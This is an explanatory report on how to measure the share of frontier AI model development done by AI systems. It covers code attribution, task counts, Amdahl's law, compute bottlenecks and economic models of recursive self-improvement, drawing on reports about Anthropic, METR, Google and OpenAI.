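# Measuring how much of each frontier AI model is built by AI

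## The work of building a frontier model, and what a share of it means

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A few companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, build these models and regularly replace them with stronger ones. A new generation is either a model that replaces an earlier one at the same company or a family of models that the company trains together. For most of the field's history, people did all the work of developing the next generation, but they now give part of it to existing models.

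Taken far enough, this leads to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and build their own more capable successors. Anthropic's June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself* said the company had not reached that point but warned that it could arrive before most institutions are ready. How close a laboratory has come depends partly on how much of each new model AI systems have built. That share is harder to measure than it sounds, because someone has to decide what counts as part of the work, what unit to count it in, and where the work on one model ends and the work on the next begins.

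### From an idea to a finished model

A language model is a neural network, a long chain of calculations whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Training sets these weights. The laboratory first has the network predict text from a very large dataset (pre-training), then adjusts it using smaller, selected datasets and rewards for good answers (post-training). A full training run occupies thousands of expensive chips, so staff first test their ideas on small models, and these tests make up much of the work.

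*Automation of AI R&D* (Owen, 2024) gives a detailed inside account of the work of building a frontier model. Owen interviewed eight researchers and engineers for about an hour each on behalf of Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI. Four of them had helped develop large language models, either at frontier laboratories or on leading open-source projects. The sample is small, the account dates from August 2024, which is old for this field, and some of the interviewees' forecasts soon became outdated. But their description of the steps is concrete and still a useful guide.

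The work starts with choosing a direction based on which problem matters and where there is room for progress. A more detailed plan follows. One participant described designing each experiment to have two distinct possible outcomes, which would decide between two hypotheses.

The next step is engineering. Someone writes a first version of the idea in code, for example a change to the network's structure, or makes existing code run faster or use less memory. The code rarely works the first time. One participant estimated that a fairly complex method takes about five rounds of debugging, and that debugging takes perhaps 70% of coding time if everything after the first failure counts.

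Preparing data is much the same kind of engineering. Staff build a dataset, change the mix of sources, train on it and see whether the results improve. Earlier AI models contribute here in a second way, because laboratories use them to write synthetic training examples and to judge newer models' answers. Owen noted in 2024 that some frontier models had already been trained partly on synthetic data. A model's output is then used in training its successor, and a count of who did which task can easily miss this contribution.

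Running large-scale experiments is a job in itself. Staff allocate chips, submit jobs and watch for hardware faults that would stop a run partway through. One participant kept a big spreadsheet of planned experiments and their timetable, and another spoke of "babysitting training runs". Participants who worked on small experiments barely mentioned this work, and one who worked with large clusters said that most of it would never appear in a research paper.

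The last steps are analysis and evaluation. Researchers check whether the results support the hypothesis, and they search a model's test scores for weak spots, such as a subtask where one recurring mistake causes most of the errors. Before release, the laboratory also tests the finished model for capabilities and dangers. The steps do not run in a fixed order. When an experiment gives an odd result partway through, the researcher forms a new hypothesis about the cause and runs a small experiment to check it.

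Training a model also requires chips, though Owen left chip design out of his study because AI researchers do not do it themselves. Anthropic names chip fabrication, the growth of the electricity grid and the bandwidth between chips as possible limits on the pace of AI progress. Including chip design in the work of building a model will give a different AI share than counting only the work of the laboratory's own staff.

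The interviews in Owen (2024), *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D*, also show a mismatch between a step's importance and the time it takes. Six of the eight participants stressed the importance of planning and choosing hypotheses, but described spending little dedicated time on them. All eight described engineering and debugging as time-consuming. They also agreed that AI would take over implementation before it took over forming hypotheses or interpreting results. Owen attributed their disagreement mostly to timing. Six expected AI to remain mainly an assistant over the following five years, and one of them called a productivity gain of 20 to 50% a very optimistic upper bound. The other two expected agents (AI systems that act on their own over many steps) to write and run experiments from plain-language descriptions.

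Less than two years later, in June 2026, Anthropic wrote that Claude, its family of models, could match or outperform skilled humans at carrying out a well-specified experiment, but that large gaps remained in choosing goals. This account is much like the two optimists' forecast, and it puts the boundary between human and AI work roughly where the interviewees had expected it, though Anthropic was describing its own product.

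### From writing code to directing agents

Anthropic divides the change in its employees' work into periods. From 2021 to 2023 they wrote code and documents on their laptops, as at any other technology company. From 2023 to 2025 they asked chatbots for short pieces of code and copied the output into their editors. In 2025 coding agents began writing and editing entire files, and by mid-2026 agents were running code themselves and passing hours of work to other agents. One employee said in the spring of 2026 that they had not written any code for about five months. Mint reported in *AI's role in building AI surging?* that in August about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on the company's most-used internal platform.

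This history affects measurement because each way of working leaves different traces. A snippet that an engineer pasted from a chat window probably entered the codebase under the engineer's name. An agent's contribution is easier to log, but the person who set the goal and rejected two earlier attempts may barely appear in the log.

People still direct the work. For *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. According to The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR's researchers heard that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people, with some signs that fully autonomous contributions will soon play a larger role. In a statement that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating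 AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish summarised METR's view as being that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

### Share, uplift and acceleration

Three figures about Anthropic from the second half of 2026 are easy to confuse, but they measure different things and can all be roughly right. In August, by the company's own rating, Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development, which on Epoch AI's scale of automation means that AI did most of a task while a person supervised. In informal polls, staff with access to the strongest internal model estimated that they were on average about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. Scripps News reported in *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that, by METR's reading, the company's models had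 made as much progress on benchmarks in one year as in the two years before, or twice the earlier pace.

AI share is the part of the work of building a model that AI systems do. Uplift is how many times more a person or team produces with AI than without it. Acceleration is the current rate of capability progress divided by an earlier rate.

A high share does not guarantee much uplift. If an agent does most of a task but checking the result takes the researcher as long as doing the task would have, AI has a large share of the work and the researcher has saved no time. Four of Owen's eight participants raised this worry about unreliable AI. Conversely, a researcher who works twice as fast with a good assistant has an uplift of 2, even if the assistant never leads a task.

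Researcher uplift also does not necessarily speed up a laboratory by the same factor. Kwa (2026), in a note for METR, defines researcher uplift as the factor by which a researcher's total effective output has grown, and points out that eight times as much code is not eight times as much research, since coding is only part of the job. Even an eightfold gain in research output per person might not make the laboratory progress eight times faster, because experiments still need chips and time, and other steps may not have sped up at all. Anthropic hit one such bottleneck when its staff could no longer review code as fast as Claude wrote it. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR treated the staff polls as very weak evidence, partly because people answered with little effort and partly because an individual's gain is not the same as a company's acceleration.

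Acceleration can also have causes other than AI, such as more chips, more staff or a better training method. The part relevant to recursive self-improvement is the AI-attributable acceleration, which would vanish if the researchers lost their AI tools. Nobody can observe it directly, because no laboratory runs an otherwise identical operation without AI for comparison. METR judged that AI probably accounted for most of Anthropic's acceleration by October 2026, but outsiders cannot fully check its reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

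### What to divide by

A share is a fraction, and it means little until its author states the denominator. There are at least five candidates.

Tasks are the most natural unit for a manager. The laboratory lists the tasks that go into a model and rates how much of each one AI did. Anthropic drew up about 15,000 tasks from its July 2026 work records and sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail, according to *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet IT之家. A plain count gives every task equal weight, so restarting a failed job counts as much as choosing the design of the next network. The list also goes out of date, because people stop doing some tasks and start doing others once AI reduces the effort they take.

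Measuring AI's share in human hours replaced, meaning the time a person would have needed for the work AI did, would give long tasks appropriate weight. Owen's participants thought in these terms when they guessed that capable agents might take over half of their working time. But somebody has to estimate hours that nobody worked, and some of the work would never have been done without AI. In April 2026, Claude produced more than 800 fixes for one class of software errors at Anthropic, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. No manager would have assigned a person to it for that long. Counting those four years would sharply increase AI's share, though the next model may be no closer to completion.

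Lines of code are easy to count, and records of them go back years. But they leave out everything that isn't code and give longer code more weight. AI's measured share also depends on which code is included. Anthropic attributed more than 80% of the code merged into its codebase in May 2026 to Claude, while its leaders gave figures of 90% or more that included scripts and experimental code.

Cost gives a common unit for work by people and AI, comparing salaries with agents' computing costs, but AI's share can look small because its labour is cheap. In one Anthropic project, agents spent 800 hours on an open problem in AI safety and used roughly $18,000 of computing, a little over $22 an hour. AI's share of the cost could shrink further as prices fall, even if agents took on more of the work. If the total includes the main training run, that expense could be much larger than both salaries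 and agents' computing costs.

The share of decisions made by AI comes closest to measuring who is in charge, but a raw count of decisions is useless. Mint reported that Anthropic's monitoring system analysed more than a billion agent decisions in August 2026, more than any human staff could make. Most of them must have been trivial compared with choosing what the next model should be good at. A useful count would weight each decision by its consequences, which people often learn only months later, if at all.

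Measures of AI's share based on hours and on decisions are likely to differ the most. If planning takes little time but a great deal depends on it, as Owen's participants described, AI could take over nearly all the hours of work in a project while people still made nearly all the important choices. Someone counting hours could then accurately report that AI had built almost the entire model, while someone counting decisions could accurately report that people had designed it with very fast help.

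### Which model the work belongs to

A laboratory that measures work in hours still has to decide which hours belong to which model. Model N−1 helps to build model N, but early copies of model N can help too. During a long training run, the laboratory saves intermediate copies of the model, and staff can use an early copy to write tests, find bugs and produce post-training data for the rest of model N's development.

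Public releases are also a poor guide to which models a lab's staff are using. The METR assessment covered three unreleased Anthropic models, called Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. Their training runs ended in July, in August to September, and in September to October 2026, respectively, as The Indian Express reported, and Anthropic's staff were already working with such internal models while the public had older ones. An engineer preparing Model 4 in August may have had help from both Model 2 and an early copy of Model 3. An outsider who attributed that month's work to the newest public model would credit the wrong generation. The same error affects estimates of progress. Anthropic put the acceleration at 1.7 times in its documentation for Haiku 5.5, while METR put it at 1.9 times because it included newer, unreleased models, according to Infobae.

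Some work contributes to more than one model. Several successive models may use the same test suites, monitoring tools, and software for distributing a training run over thousands of chips. An idea that fails on one model may also succeed on a later one. A laboratory could count shared work toward whichever model comes next or divide it among all the models that use it, and the two rules would produce different shares from the same records.

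Anthropic's automation index avoids the problem by measuring work by month rather than by model. Its 26% figure covers the company's work in August 2026. For a laboratory that finishes a training run every month or two, a monthly figure is a reasonable proxy for a model generation, although it combines work on several models at different stages. An accurate figure for each model would require records that connect people, agents and results. Anthropic seems to hold some of these. According to thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the data Anthropic showed METR included headcounts, the attribution of progress to specific staff members, and spending on agents over time. The public version of the assessment contains only a summary of that list.

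## How a share of the work turns into speed

A laboratory that knows its AI share still doesn't know how much faster it is working. The simplest way to get from one to the other comes from computer engineering. In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl argued that speeding up one part of a calculation helps only until the other parts take up most of the running time. Amdahl's law expresses this as a formula:

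S = 1 / ((1 − f) + f / s)

Here f is the share of the original hours that AI takes over, s is how many times faster AI does that part, and S is how many times faster the whole job gets done.

Suppose a project takes people 100 hours, and AI takes over 80 of them and works 10 times as fast. Those 80 hours shrink to 8 and people still need their 20, so the project takes 28 hours and S is 100 divided by 28, or about 3.6. Faster AI soon stops making much difference. At 100 times human speed the project still takes 20.8 hours, and even if AI finished its part instantly, the 20 human hours would remain, so S cannot exceed 5. Automating 90 hours instead of 80 raises S above that limit even at the original tenfold speed, because the project then takes 19 hours and S is about 5.3.

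The formula assumes that the steps happen one after another and that the amount of work stays the same. Neither assumption is quite true in a laboratory, where people can do something else while agents run. But the formula explains why a very high AI share can go with a modest gain in speed.

### Why the measured share can fall as automation deepens

In the example, AI does 80% of the project, measured by the original hours. After automation, the project takes 28 hours and AI works for 8 of them, so its share of the clock time is 29%. If the next model works four times faster, AI's part takes 2 hours out of 22, and its share falls to 9% even though it does the same tasks as before.

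New tasks have a similar effect. When experiments become easier to run, researchers run more of them, and somebody has to interpret the results and check the agents' work, as Anthropic found when code review became a bottleneck. Suppose automation adds 30 hours of new work that only people can do. Measured in the hours a person would have needed, AI's share falls from 80 out of 100 to 80 out of 130, or 62%, although AI still does every task it did before. New work can also raise the share, as Claude's 800 software fixes did.

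The share used in Amdahl's law is the share of the *original* hours. Using the 29% instead would give a speed-up of about 1.3, when the real figure is 3.6. A laboratory could avoid this mistake by rating a fixed list of tasks from a base year alongside its current list, much as statisticians track inflation with a fixed basket of goods. The fixed list would show how far automation had gone, and the current list would show what people still spend their time on.

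### Adding compute

Researchers who work faster with the same number of chips will soon be waiting for their experiments to finish. Economists describe such limits with a production function, a formula for the output that a given mix of inputs yields. A common one for AI research combines research labour L, from people and AI together, with the computing power K available for experiments:

R = [a·K^ρ + (1 − a)·L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

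R is the effective research effort and a is the weight of compute. The important number is σ, the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily compute and labour can replace each other. If labour becomes 1% more expensive relative to compute, a laboratory that wants to keep its costs down will raise its ratio of compute to labour by σ percent. If σ is above 1, the inputs are substitutes, and enough labour can make up for a shortage of chips. If it is below 1, they are complements, and a fixed stock of chips limits research however much labour the laboratory adds. At 0, they work only in fixed proportions, like taxis and drivers.

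The weight a can come from what laboratories spend. Ho and Whitfill (2025) guessed in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* that compute takes about two thirds of a frontier laboratory's research budget and staff the rest. With that weight, the formula gives these results when AI multiplies research labour by four and the number of chips stays the same.

| Elasticity of substitution (σ) | Research effort with 4 times the labour | Research effort with unlimited labour |
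|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 times | 1.0 times |
| 0.5 | 1.3 times | 1.5 times |
| 1 | 1.6 times | no ceiling |
| 2.58 | 1.8 times | no ceiling |

A fourfold uplift therefore less than doubles research effort in every row. Progress may rise by even less, because parallel research teams duplicate some of each other's work.

Better algorithms are also only one source of progress, since laboratories train each generation of models on more chips. If algorithms account for two fifths of progress and research on them runs 1.6 times as fast, the overall acceleration is 0.4 × 1.6 + 0.6, or about 1.2. This is one reason METR could find that Anthropic's pace of progress had roughly doubled while the company's staff estimated their own uplift at about 12.

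The two-fifths figure comes from Greenblatt (2024), in *A breakdown of AI capability levels focused on AI R&D labor acceleration*, which proposes describing AI systems by how much they speed up research labour. In Greenblatt's definition, a "3x AI" is as useful to an AI company as having its employees run three times faster, compared with a world that has only the AI systems publicly available in January 2023. The company may spend as much on running the AI as it spends on salaries. He describes four levels:

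- 3x AIs, which feel roughly as smart as a fairly junior engineer but know far more and work faster.
- 10x AIs, which feel as smart as a median engineer at a top AI company.
- AIs that beat top human experts at virtually every task a person can do remotely, at least twice as fast and at no more than five times the cost.
- AIs that are far more capable than people in general, about which he says almost nothing can be predicted.

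Greenblatt guessed that 3x AIs would make overall AI progress about 1.6 times as fast and 10x AIs about 3.2 times as fast. For the 3x case, he cut the added speed by a quarter to allow for limited compute, so algorithm research runs at 2.5 times its old pace, and then applied the two-fifths weight. He also suggested a rougher method, taking the square root of the labour multiplier. With a multiplier of four, algorithm research would go twice as fast and overall progress 1.4 times as fast.

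Greenblatt based the levels on labour because people disagree about how much compute holds research back, and a definition that included compute would bring that disagreement into every discussion of what an AI can do. But it is also hard to decide what counts as labour. One reader pointed out that laboratories train reasoning models using other AI models to generate data and grade answers. Staff who worked twice as fast but had no AI for those jobs might be unable to build such a model at all, so a fairly weak AI could already count as more than doubling research labour. Greenblatt replied that he meant only work that employees would otherwise do or typically do, and conceded that this made the definition less precise.

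### How far labour can replace compute

Hardly any direct evidence exists on σ for AI research. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate it from the behaviour of four laboratories (OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek) between 2014 and 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages over that period, and they used how far each laboratory shifted from researchers towards computing power in response to work out how interchangeable the two were.

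Their basic version gave a σ of 2.58, which makes labour and compute strong substitutes. Their second version allowed for the possibility that a laboratory needs experiments close in size to its largest models. Such experiments became more expensive even as computing power got cheaper, because the models grew so quickly. This version gave a σ of −0.10. The economic model doesn't allow a negative value, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from 0, and at 0 extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

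So the same data support nearly opposite conclusions, and the data are poor. There are only 27 observations, one per laboratory per year, and the headcounts don't separate researchers from other staff. Whitfill and Wu also had no historical data on research compute spending, so they relied on a press report about OpenAI in 2024 and assumed that every laboratory used a third as much compute for research as for training in every year. They warn that this could badly distort the lower estimate, because it implies that the number of large experiments a laboratory could run never changed.

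Researchers at Epoch AI had earlier cited an estimate of 0.7 for σ between labour and capital in US manufacturing, and argued that a similar figure for AI research would soon stop any acceleration driven by software alone. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Tom Davidson, calculates that if labour and compute have equal weight, a σ of 0.7 would limit software progress to about 6 times its current pace, even with unlimited numbers of superhuman AI researchers. The limit is 2 times the current pace at a σ of 0.5 and 32 times at 0.83, and there is no limit at 1.

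Davidson thinks the manufacturing figures are a poor guide. They come from settings in which the ratio of labour to capital varied by a factor of about two, while automated research could change it by many orders of magnitude. They also measure the effect of adding workers, but AI researchers could become smarter and faster as well. And laboratories can save compute in ways that have no equivalent in a washing-machine factory, such as running smaller experiments or stopping a failing one early.

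He also argues that the number of experiments is what matters, and that it can grow without new chips. If an algorithm becomes twice as efficient, a laboratory can run twice as many experiments at a given level of capability. A sceptic can answer that only experiments near the size of the largest models count. Davidson responds that the number of these the world can run has fallen considerably over the past ten years, yet progress in algorithms hasn't slowed. This is a good argument against a σ near 0, and it conflicts with the constant number of experiments behind Whitfill and Wu's lower estimate. It supports a σ near 1 less strongly, because laboratories were quickly adding staff and chips over the same decade, which could have hidden a moderate bottleneck.

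Davidson settled on a value between about 0.83 and 1. In that range, scarce compute would limit an acceleration only a little in its early stages but could limit it a lot later. He gave a 10 to 40% chance of a software intelligence explosion, meaning a 100,000-fold increase in effective training compute within a year without more hardware.

Ho and Whitfill, writing for Epoch AI, think we would now learn more from experiments than from further arguments of this kind. A laboratory could randomly assign groups of researchers different compute budgets and compare how much each group improves an algorithm. It could also check how often a method that works on a small model still works on a large one. If small tests transfer well, compute is less of a bottleneck.

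### When the loop sustains itself

A one-time uplift raises a laboratory's speed only once. For progress to keep accelerating, each improvement in AI has to add enough research effort to produce the next improvement sooner, even though ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones.

Researchers usually compare the two forces using the return to research, r. If doubling cumulative research effort doubles the efficiency of AI software, r is 1, and if it quadruples the efficiency, r is 2. Once AI does all the research and nothing else holds it back, progress accelerates if r is above 1 and fades if it is below. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, concluded from past software progress that the feedback could be strong enough for progress to accelerate. Ho and Whitfill's central estimates from counts of published papers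 were also above 1, though with wide margins of error. But if compute accounts for two thirds of research effort and stays fixed, and σ is 1, only a third of the return remains. That correction put all of their estimates below 1.

These calculations assume that AI has already taken over research. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) instead asked how strong the loop is today. They avoid the term "recursive self-improvement" because people use it to mean different things. They use "self-sustaining acceleration" to mean that AI is enough to make progress accelerate without growth in staff, chips or other outside inputs. Full automation doesn't guarantee this, because the difficulty of finding new ideas could grow faster than AI improves.

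Their condition multiplies three quantities, and the loop sustains itself if the product is greater than 1:

1. The return to research, meaning how fast algorithms become more efficient relative to the growth in research effort. They set it to 1, on the estimate that both had been tripling every year.
2. How much research effort increases when AI becomes more capable.
3. How much more capable AI becomes when algorithms become more efficient. They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. On their estimate of 6.5, a doubling of efficiency adds about 4.5 points.

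With a return of 1, research effort has to double for efficiency to keep doubling at the same pace. The 4.5 ECI points gained from one doubling of efficiency must therefore make research twice as productive, or roughly 15% more productive per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so by this estimate Anthropic would cross the threshold if switching to the newer model made its research 15% more productive.

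To see whether AI is that useful, the economists compared Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025 and scores 16 points lower. They assumed that the older model gave no uplift. For the newer one, they used the fourfold uplift that Anthropic's engineers reported in a survey. Spread over 16 points, that is about 9% per point, well short of 15%. Two points they made would lower the 9% further: the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and research effort rises by less than the uplift on human tasks because labour is only one of its inputs.

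The comparison is crude, though, partly because the survey came from the documentation for another model, Claude Mythos Preview. An average over 16 points also hides any recent increase in AI's usefulness per point, which the economists think is rising. At 15% per point, a gain of 16 points would have needed an uplift of about 11. Anthropic's staff reported a twelvefold uplift later in 2026, but they were using a stronger model, which presumably scores more than 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet and so would need a larger uplift to reach 15% per point.

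The 15% threshold is no more certain. It depends on a 2024 estimate that algorithms become three times as efficient each year. Cunningham and colleagues also list a 2026 estimate of ten times a year. Using that estimate and changing nothing else lowers the threshold to about 7%, and the 9% would exceed it. On the other hand, OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. If total research effort has also been growing faster than the economists assumed, the return to research is lower and the threshold is higher. In a note for METR (2026), two of the economists, Whitfill and Cunningham, called the calibration very loose and said they couldn't rule out a substantial acceleration.

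A loop that passes the test may later fail it. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of a system with two necessary algorithms, where AI can improve only one. As that one gets more efficient, the other accounts for nearly all the computation, and further gains shrink, as in Amdahl's law. They call the result a growth spurt. Some algorithms are also close to a natural limit. A program that already uses a chip at 50% efficiency can only become twice as fast. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent to a robot that helps pick apples but can reach only up to a certain height. A burst of easy improvements may therefore be weak evidence of how well the agent will do on harder ones.

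### Why a larger AI share is not enough

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) includes the AI share in its condition for self-sustaining acceleration. In its model, AI can improve research by becoming capable of a larger share of the tasks, or by becoming more efficient and doing more work per chip on the tasks it already performs. The acceleration sustains itself only if both improve fast enough, and faster progress in one can't make up for slow progress in the other.

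If only efficiency improves, the remaining human tasks limit research output. The limit is looser than under Amdahl's law because Tadepalli assumes that a laboratory can partly make up for less of one kind of task by doing more of another. When AI can do 80% of the work, his central value for this substitution caps output at about 62 times the human-only level, compared with 5 times under Amdahl's law, but getting near that cap takes almost unlimited AI labour. If only the AI share grows, the laboratory has to spread the same number of chips over more tasks, and its supply of AI researchers doesn't increase. Progress could then slow even as the AI share rises.

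Nobody has a full list of research tasks to calculate the share from, so Tadepalli estimated its growth from the spread of task lengths in METR's test suite and from METR's time horizons, the length of task that a model completes half the time. On his central estimate, each time the time horizon doubles, AI becomes able to do about 60% of the work that only people could do before. But task length is a rough measure of difficulty, and METR's 96 tasks may not closely resemble the work of a frontier laboratory.

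He calculated returns of 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency, both of which have to exceed 1. He repeated the calculation 200,000 times with inputs drawn from the range of published evidence, and both conditions held in 49% of the draws. He warns against reading this figure as the probability of an intelligence explosion. He puts more trust in the finding that efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80% of the draws. If he's right, a laboratory that publishes only its AI share leaves out the more informative number.

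Tadepalli's result is compatible with the finding that the loop currently falls short, because he asks where past rates of improvement would lead in the long run, while Cunningham and colleagues estimate how much the latest models add to research now. His model leaves out the compute that laboratories need for experiments and training, so it can't settle the dispute over σ.

### People and AI as complements

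It is unclear how long people will keep doing part of the work. Paleka (2025), in *Slow takeoff for AI R&D, fast takeoff for everything else*, argues that for now the better way to speed up research is to combine the different strengths of people and AI. AI can write code, monitor experiments and flag odd results, and laboratories can train it for these tasks because examples are easy to generate and answers are easy to check. Choosing good ideas takes research taste, which is much harder to train because evidence that an idea was good is sparse and arrives long after someone proposed it. Paleka concludes that tests of whether AI can do research alone reveal little about how fast a laboratory is speeding up.

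That conclusion fits the arithmetic, since an AI that can't finish any project by itself could still do 80 hours of a 100-hour project. Amdahl's law limits what such a partnership can achieve while the human part stays the same size, but that part may shrink. Paleka himself expects models to take over more and more of a laboratory's decisions, partly by imitating its staff, until measuring the individual researcher's productivity no longer makes sense. Models may also acquire taste. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Anthropic comparison in which Mythos Preview made better research decisions than people 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for the company's 2025 models.

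Acceleration could also become self-sustaining while people still do some of the work. In Tadepalli's model, AI never takes over every task, but this can still happen if the human share shrinks quickly enough and AI labour becomes cheap enough.

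## Records of code and agent use

Estimating how much AI speeds up a laboratory requires measuring how much of the work AI does. Companies most often publish figures from their code records, because software teams already keep a detailed history of every change. Laboratories now also report how many agents their staff run and what that use would cost at public prices. Both kinds of record are easy to collect and can cover a whole company, unlike interviews or controlled trials. But companies keep them to manage software and computing budgets, so they are only indirect evidence of how much of the next model AI is building.

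### How a line of code gets an author

Engineers at a software company edit their own copies of a shared codebase, and the company merges each change into the main version after a reviewer approves it. The version-control software stores the author's name, the date and every line added or deleted. The named author is usually a person even if an agent wrote the code, so identifying AI-written code requires another record. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can add a note to a change that lists Claude as co-author. A company can also match the edits in an agent's logs against the lines that reach the main version. With older autocomplete tools, the editor can count the characters a programmer typed and those they accepted from suggestions.

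None of these methods detects code that an engineer pasted from an AI chat window. Ordinary programs also generate some files, such as lists of the software versions a project depends on, and those lines have no author in any useful sense. If an engineer replaces half of an agent's draft, the agent gets all the credit when credit is assigned by whole changes, but only half when it is assigned by surviving lines.

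Such gaps help explain why Anthropic's figure of over 80% for May 2026 is lower than the 90% or more that its leaders give for a wider range of code. The lower figure covers only lines merged to production that the company can attribute to Claude. Anthropic calls the figure conservative because its attribution system misses some of Claude's work and the remaining lines include generated files that no person wrote.

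How lines are counted and credited could alone account for much of the difference. Suppose that out of 100 merged lines, the system credits 82 to Claude, 8 are in generated files, and 10 appear to be human-written. Leaving out the generated files raises Claude's share to 82 out of 92, or 89%. If Claude also wrote 3 of the 10 lines that appear to be human-written, its share is 92%.

A measure of who is building the models should count experimental code, since much of a researcher's code tests an idea on a small model and never reaches production. The production codebase also includes software that has little to do with training, such as the claude.ai website, so a count limited to model development would be more useful. Anthropic's published share covers the whole codebase, but the records for a narrower count exist, because METR saw figures on code for some individual research teams, according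 to thezvi.

Even a complete log would record only who wrote each line, not who decided what it should do. An engineer who specifies an algorithm in detail gets no credit in a line count if Claude writes the code. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. A model read each session, listed the meaningful decisions and assigned each one to the user or to Claude. On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as which approach to take and what counts as finished. Claude made about 80% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change and what code to write.

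The study also found that Claude did more per instruction for people who knew their subject. A typical prompt in an expert's session led to 12 actions and 3,200 words of output, compared with about 5 actions and 600 words in a novice's. So a person's knowledge can increase the amount of work recorded as done by AI. The sample came from Claude Code's users in general, and the split may differ inside a frontier laboratory.

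### The published figures

Google has published one of the longest series of figures on AI-written code. In October 2024 its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told investors that AI generated more than a quarter of the company's new code, which engineers then reviewed and accepted, as Al-Sibai reported in *Google CEO Says 25 Percent of Its Code Is Now AI-Generated*. The share reached 50% by autumn 2025 and 75% by April 2026, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI*. These figures cover all of Google, including Search, YouTube and Android, so they are weak evidence of how its AI researchers build Gemini.

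Other companies' figures count different things. Microsoft's figure of 20 to 30%, from April 2025, covered only the code in some projects. Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company's new code is AI-generated* (2026) reported that Meta was aiming for a level similar to Google's by the middle of 2026. But in *Google says AI now generates 75% of its new code*, Jacobs describes the target as 65% of engineers on some teams using AI for more than 75% of their code. If every engineer contributed the same amount of code, a team could meet that target with AI writing just under half of its code.

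In October 2026 Pichai said that the percentage was no longer a meaningful measure, because AI now influences nearly every line that Google ships. According to Mint's *Why Google CEO Sundar Pichai thinks asking 'how much code AI writes' is the wrong question*, he pointed instead to the first four weeks of Argon, Google's newest AI system for coding, when engineers submitted 30% more changes and reversed a third fewer. Later that month he told investors that the Chrome, Ads and Search teams had used Argon to ship 35% more code with 30% fewer errors, as The Free Press Journal's *Google's AI Push Is Lifting Search* reported.

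Counting errors as well as output is an improvement, though a four-week comparison with no control group can't show how much of the change the tool caused. Pichai is right that the percentage is becoming less useful. An agent that needs detailed instructions for every function and an agent that plans a large migration by itself could each write 95% of a company's code.

Anthropic's share rose much faster than Google's. Claude wrote a low single-digit percentage of the company's merged code before Anthropic released a preview of Claude Code in February 2025, and more than 80% in May 2026. The number of lines merged per engineer per day was flat from 2021 to 2024, began to rise in 2025, when Claude started running code itself, and rose faster in 2026 as agents worked for longer without help. By the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as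 in 2024.

Together, the two figures suggest that 80% is too low. If an engineer merged 100 lines a day in 2024, an eightfold rise would make that 800, and the 20% not attributed to Claude would be 160. Engineers would then be writing more code by hand than before they had agents, though some have stopped writing code altogether. More likely, much of that 20% is generated files and work by Claude that the system missed. This check is rough because the eightfold rise is for a typical engineer and the 80% is for the whole company.

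AI can also write a high share of the code without replacing much human work. If an engineer still wrote 100 lines a day and Claude added 700, the AI share would be 88%, but Claude would have replaced none of the engineer's original coding.

OpenAI has reported the volume of code it ships rather than the share written by AI. Code shipped per active contributor has risen several-fold since before 2025, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents For More Work Hours*. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) warns that such counts are easy to gather but hard to interpret, because nobody knows how closely they follow research progress.

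### More code and more value

Anthropic similarly warns that the eightfold rise it reports is "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because lines measure quantity rather than quality. It also says it doesn't reward staff for the number of lines they write. That removes one reason to pad the code, but an AI system may still use more lines than a person would for the same job.

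Kwa tried to estimate how much more research the extra code implies. He assumed new lines are as good and as compact as old ones, and every economic model he tried then gave an uplift of more than 2 from coding agents alone. His argument rests partly on how much other work each line of code requires. Suppose engineers used to spend half their time coding, and each line always required a fixed amount of other work, such as planning. Even instant coding could then only double their code output. An eightfold rise would therefore mean they now produce much more code per hour of other work.

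The value of that additional code depends on how well it substitutes for the other work. If coding was half of the job and the elasticity of substitution is 1, research output rises by a factor of the square root of 8, or about 2.8. If coding was a quarter of the job, output rises by a factor of about 1.7. Kwa says this conclusion is his own opinion and that others at METR disagree.

One reader of Kwa's note objected that easier coding may just lead a team to test more product ideas while finding good ones about as often as before. If so, most of the extra code would belong to ideas that the team drops.

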